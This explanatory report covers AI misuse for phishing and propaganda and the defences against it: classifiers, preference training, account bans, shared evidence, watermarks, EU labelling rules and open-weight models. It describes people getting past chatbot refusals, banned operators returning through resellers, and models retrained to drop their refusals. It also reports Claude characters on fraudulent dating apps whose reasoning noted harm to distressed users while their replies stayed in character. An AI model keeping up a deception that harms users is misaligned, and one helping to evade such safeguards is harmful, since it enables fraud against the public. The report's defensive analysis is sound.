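Google said it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards after Reuters contacted it, but gave no details. Meta said it keeps testing its models and investing in protections. Anthropic said it may suspend or close the accounts of people who use Claude for phishing. OpenAI declined to comment on the results but said it relies on several layers of safety, including investigators who look for abuse. DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok, didn't respond.

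Reuters' test shows that, in 2025, someone without special technical skills could get past the refusals of every chatbot tested. It doesn't show how often ordinary requests for phishing succeed, because the reporters were looking for failures. The companies have since released newer models, and the results may not apply to them.

### Can training make a model write less propaganda?

Jose and colleagues first tried a simple safeguard, a standing instruction telling GPT-4o not to produce propaganda. When they asked it for propaganda, their detector classified 99% of its articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction.

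They then trained Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same topics, one written as propaganda and one written neutrally. They compared three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate the neutral articles.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it to make the neutral article in each pair more likely than the propaganda.
- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** combines imitation and comparison in a single step.

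The researchers asked each version for propaganda on 250 new topics. They also counted rhetorical techniques such as name-calling, exaggeration and appeals to fear.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people checked 50 articles written by the ORPO-trained model. One judged 49 of them not to be propaganda, and the other judged that none were, so the improvement wasn't just the result of detector error.

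The training taught the model to write about a topic neutrally, but it did not necessarily make the model's claims more accurate, because a false accusation can also be written in a neutral tone. The method might therefore work better against inflammatory posts than against a fake exposé written like a newspaper article. A developer would also need to check that the model could still write legitimate persuasive text, such as a campaign speech.

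### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier is separate software that sorts text into categories. Willner told Reuters that chatbots generally use one set of classifiers to check the request before it reaches the model and another to check the answer before the user sees it. The second check can catch harmful text that the model should have refused to write.

Companies can make a classifier more or less strict without retraining the model, but the same problem of judging intent remains. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for violations of its election rules, though its April update doesn't give the classifiers' error rates.

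Some of the most visible filters deal with other dangers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters, which pass some requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no requests passed on this way. A phishing campaign might count as a cybersecurity threat, but an invented political scandal would fit neither category.

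Companies can also consider what they know about a user when deciding how the model should respond to a request. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, describes training the model to refuse more broadly when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. This could reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness, because most users would keep the ordinary limits. It depends on flagging the right people, though, and the company has little information about new accounts.

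### Monitoring and banning accounts

Providers can monitor accounts to detect a purpose that isn't clear from any single request. One request for a post praising a minister is normal, but repeated requests for batches of 50 posts that must look spontaneous suggest a campaign. Williams and colleagues argue that companies should look for patterns of misuse instead of relying on models to judge single requests.

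Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the fullest recent account of this work. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, nine of which were influence operations. Anthropic rated the reach of these nine on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Reach |
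|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio and news in the Central African Republic | Outside researchers' tip | 4 |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Its own investigation | 2 |
| Fake accounts and invented dossiers in Malaysia | Its own detection | 2 |
| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Its own detection | Not given |
| Campaigns by three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Its own investigation | 3 |
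| Invented news for rural voters in Bangladesh | Its own investigation | 3 |
| Impersonation and propaganda by an exiled Iranian opposition group | Its own investigation | 2 |
| Posts praising Kenya's government | A tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed from the United Arab Emirates | Its own investigation | 3 |

Anthropic can sometimes see an operation while people are still planning it, which a social media platform usually can't. But the low ratings don't prove that the bans worked, because many influence operations fail to find an audience anyway, and there is no comparison group of similar operations that weren't banned. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what share of misuse it catches.

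Some operators had already produced a lot of text. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, although Anthropic says it stopped the operation early. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, and called the material fake news in their own notes.

In the Central African Republic case, the operator wanted to provoke action against real people by naming them as militants, and Claude refused to name them. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused some of the work after identifying an invented dossier as material for political defamation. These refusals limited what the operators got from the model, but both kept using it for other parts of their campaigns until bans ended their access.

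Anthropic also found AI being misused for phishing. A group that it links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, using AI to register web addresses, send phishing emails and check which attacks had succeeded. In a separate case, an Iranian user developed fake login pages and spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from this user, but its safeguards were less reliable when a request revealed less of the user's purpose.

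The clearest example of hidden intent is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a Chinese company. The apps promised conversations with real people, but about three quarters of the profiles belonged to characters played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users who used up their allowance had to pay to keep talking.

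No single exchange revealed the fraud, because Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified harm, for example when a user was seriously ill or distressed, but its replies stayed in character. A better-trained model might have stopped in those cases. In the other conversations, the evidence of fraud was in the apps' advertising and payment system, which Claude had no access to.

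Banning an account doesn't always keep the person out. Anthropic expects the operator in Bangladesh to try again. In a case about biological research, a service that gave scientists covert access to Claude was back within days of a ban. Banned users may return with stolen credentials or buy access from resellers, so Anthropic also builds detectors for each operation's habits, which may identify the same person under a new name.

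### Sharing evidence

When an operation uses models from more than one company, each company sees only part of it. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. Anthropic passed its findings to the companies concerned, and to Apple and Google, whose stores offered the apps.

Sharing information can also help when someone moves between services. The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban. In the Central African case, outside researchers supplied the first tip and independently confirmed who was involved. Outside evidence therefore helped with two of the nine influence operations, though Anthropic found most of the nine itself.

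Published reports give platforms and journalists web addresses and account names to check. But the company decides which cases to publish and how much to reveal, and its evidence is hard for outsiders to verify. The reports also don't measure how many operations other companies stopped because of a shared tip.

### How do watermarks work?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a reader can't see. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, then slightly favours tokens from one half. The division changes with each token. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens in a text.

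Human writing should contain about 50% favoured tokens. For a text of T tokens, g of them favoured, the detector calculates:

z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

The result, z, measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. If 60% of the tokens are favoured, z is 2 for a 100-token email and about 6.3 for a 1,000-token article. A human-written email would score 2 or more by chance about once in 44 cases, which is far too often for an email filter, while a human-written article would reach 6.3 less than once in a billion cases.

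Watermarks work better in long articles than in short lures. Standard business phrases make lures even harder to watermark because they leave the software few natural alternatives. Editing also weakens the watermark. A watermark shows only that a model wrote an email, not that the email is fraudulent.

Like an authorship detector, a watermark could be more useful to investigators looking for links between supposedly independent news sites. Providers can also add a label to a file's metadata, but the label doesn't carry over when someone copies the text into an email or a post.

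### What does the law require?

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with marks that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems put on the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

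Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 set the later date. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on the duties and that there is a voluntary code of practice for marking content. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Companies don't have to label content they published before the duty applied.

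The duty doesn't cover AI that only assists with standard editing, and attackers often use models to polish messages they have already drafted. A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires people to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Usercentrics' *EU AI Act* explains that this rule exempts text that a person reviews before publication. The rule wouldn't cover a private phishing email, which isn't published to inform the public.

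People who commit fraud are unlikely to follow a disclosure rule. The marking duty is more promising because it applies to the provider, so a user's text may be marked even if the user doesn't want it to be. But the duty has covered older systems for only a few days, and there is no evidence yet that it has reduced phishing or fabricated scandal posts.

US laws against AI-assisted fraud mostly target the person who commits it. Reuters cites a Texas law that makes it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages but doesn't hold the AI company liable. Such laws may deter some offenders within reach of the police, but they give providers little direct reason to improve their safeguards.

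### Do open-weight models make these safeguards pointless?

A provider can't filter requests to an open-weight model or monitor the people who run it. Users can also leave out the watermark and retrain the model to undo its refusals. CopyCop's operators appear to use models retrained in this way.

Many small models rarely refuse even without such changes. McCutcheon and Brogly (2025), in *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?*, asked 14 open-weight models for a total of 28,000 fake headlines. The models refused 19 times, or 0.07%. Seven never refused, and the model that refused most often did so for 0.5% of its requests.

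The requests in this test were easy to comply with. Many of the headlines were about aliens or miracle cures, which would fool few people and could pass as satire, and the researchers didn't ask for accusations against particular people. But the models also wrote plausible headlines about politics and public health, and a computer with a single gaming graphics card produced each one in less than half a second.

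Running a model privately is also cheap. Williams and colleagues estimated the cost of writing ten false articles a day for a month:

| Writer | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| A commercial writing service | $4,500 |
| Llama 3 on a rented computer | $9 |
| Gemini through Google's paid service | $0.30 |

A ban from Gemini would therefore have raised the cost thirtyfold, but only to $9. If computing costs were the main obstacle, bans would achieve almost nothing.

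The argument for bans is that getting around them takes time and skill. Many of the operators that Anthropic caught could have used open-weight models. Instead, some disguised their location, registered with foreign phone numbers or went through resellers to reach Claude, which suggests that Claude offered them something that open-weight models didn't. Operators also left evidence in their conversations with Claude. Anthropic identified the Iranian bodies partly because their staff mentioned their institutions and roles.

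The economic model by Heiding and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how quickly a provider must ban accounts to make phishing unprofitable. With a 10% click rate and the medium chance that a click yields money, a message brings in about 32 cents, or about 23 cents after subtracting the cost of the message and the attacker's time. If replacing a banned account costs $20 in money and effort, a figure chosen only for illustration, the provider would have to ban each account within about 86 messages to remove the profit.

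Open-weight models limit how much bans can deter attackers. Once dealing with bans is more trouble than setting up a private model, an attacker has a reason to switch. Groups with technical staff reach that point sooner than someone working alone, so bans probably deter amateurs more than professionals. Bans also can't undo finished work. Anthropic banned a developer who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system runs on local models and stayed in operation.
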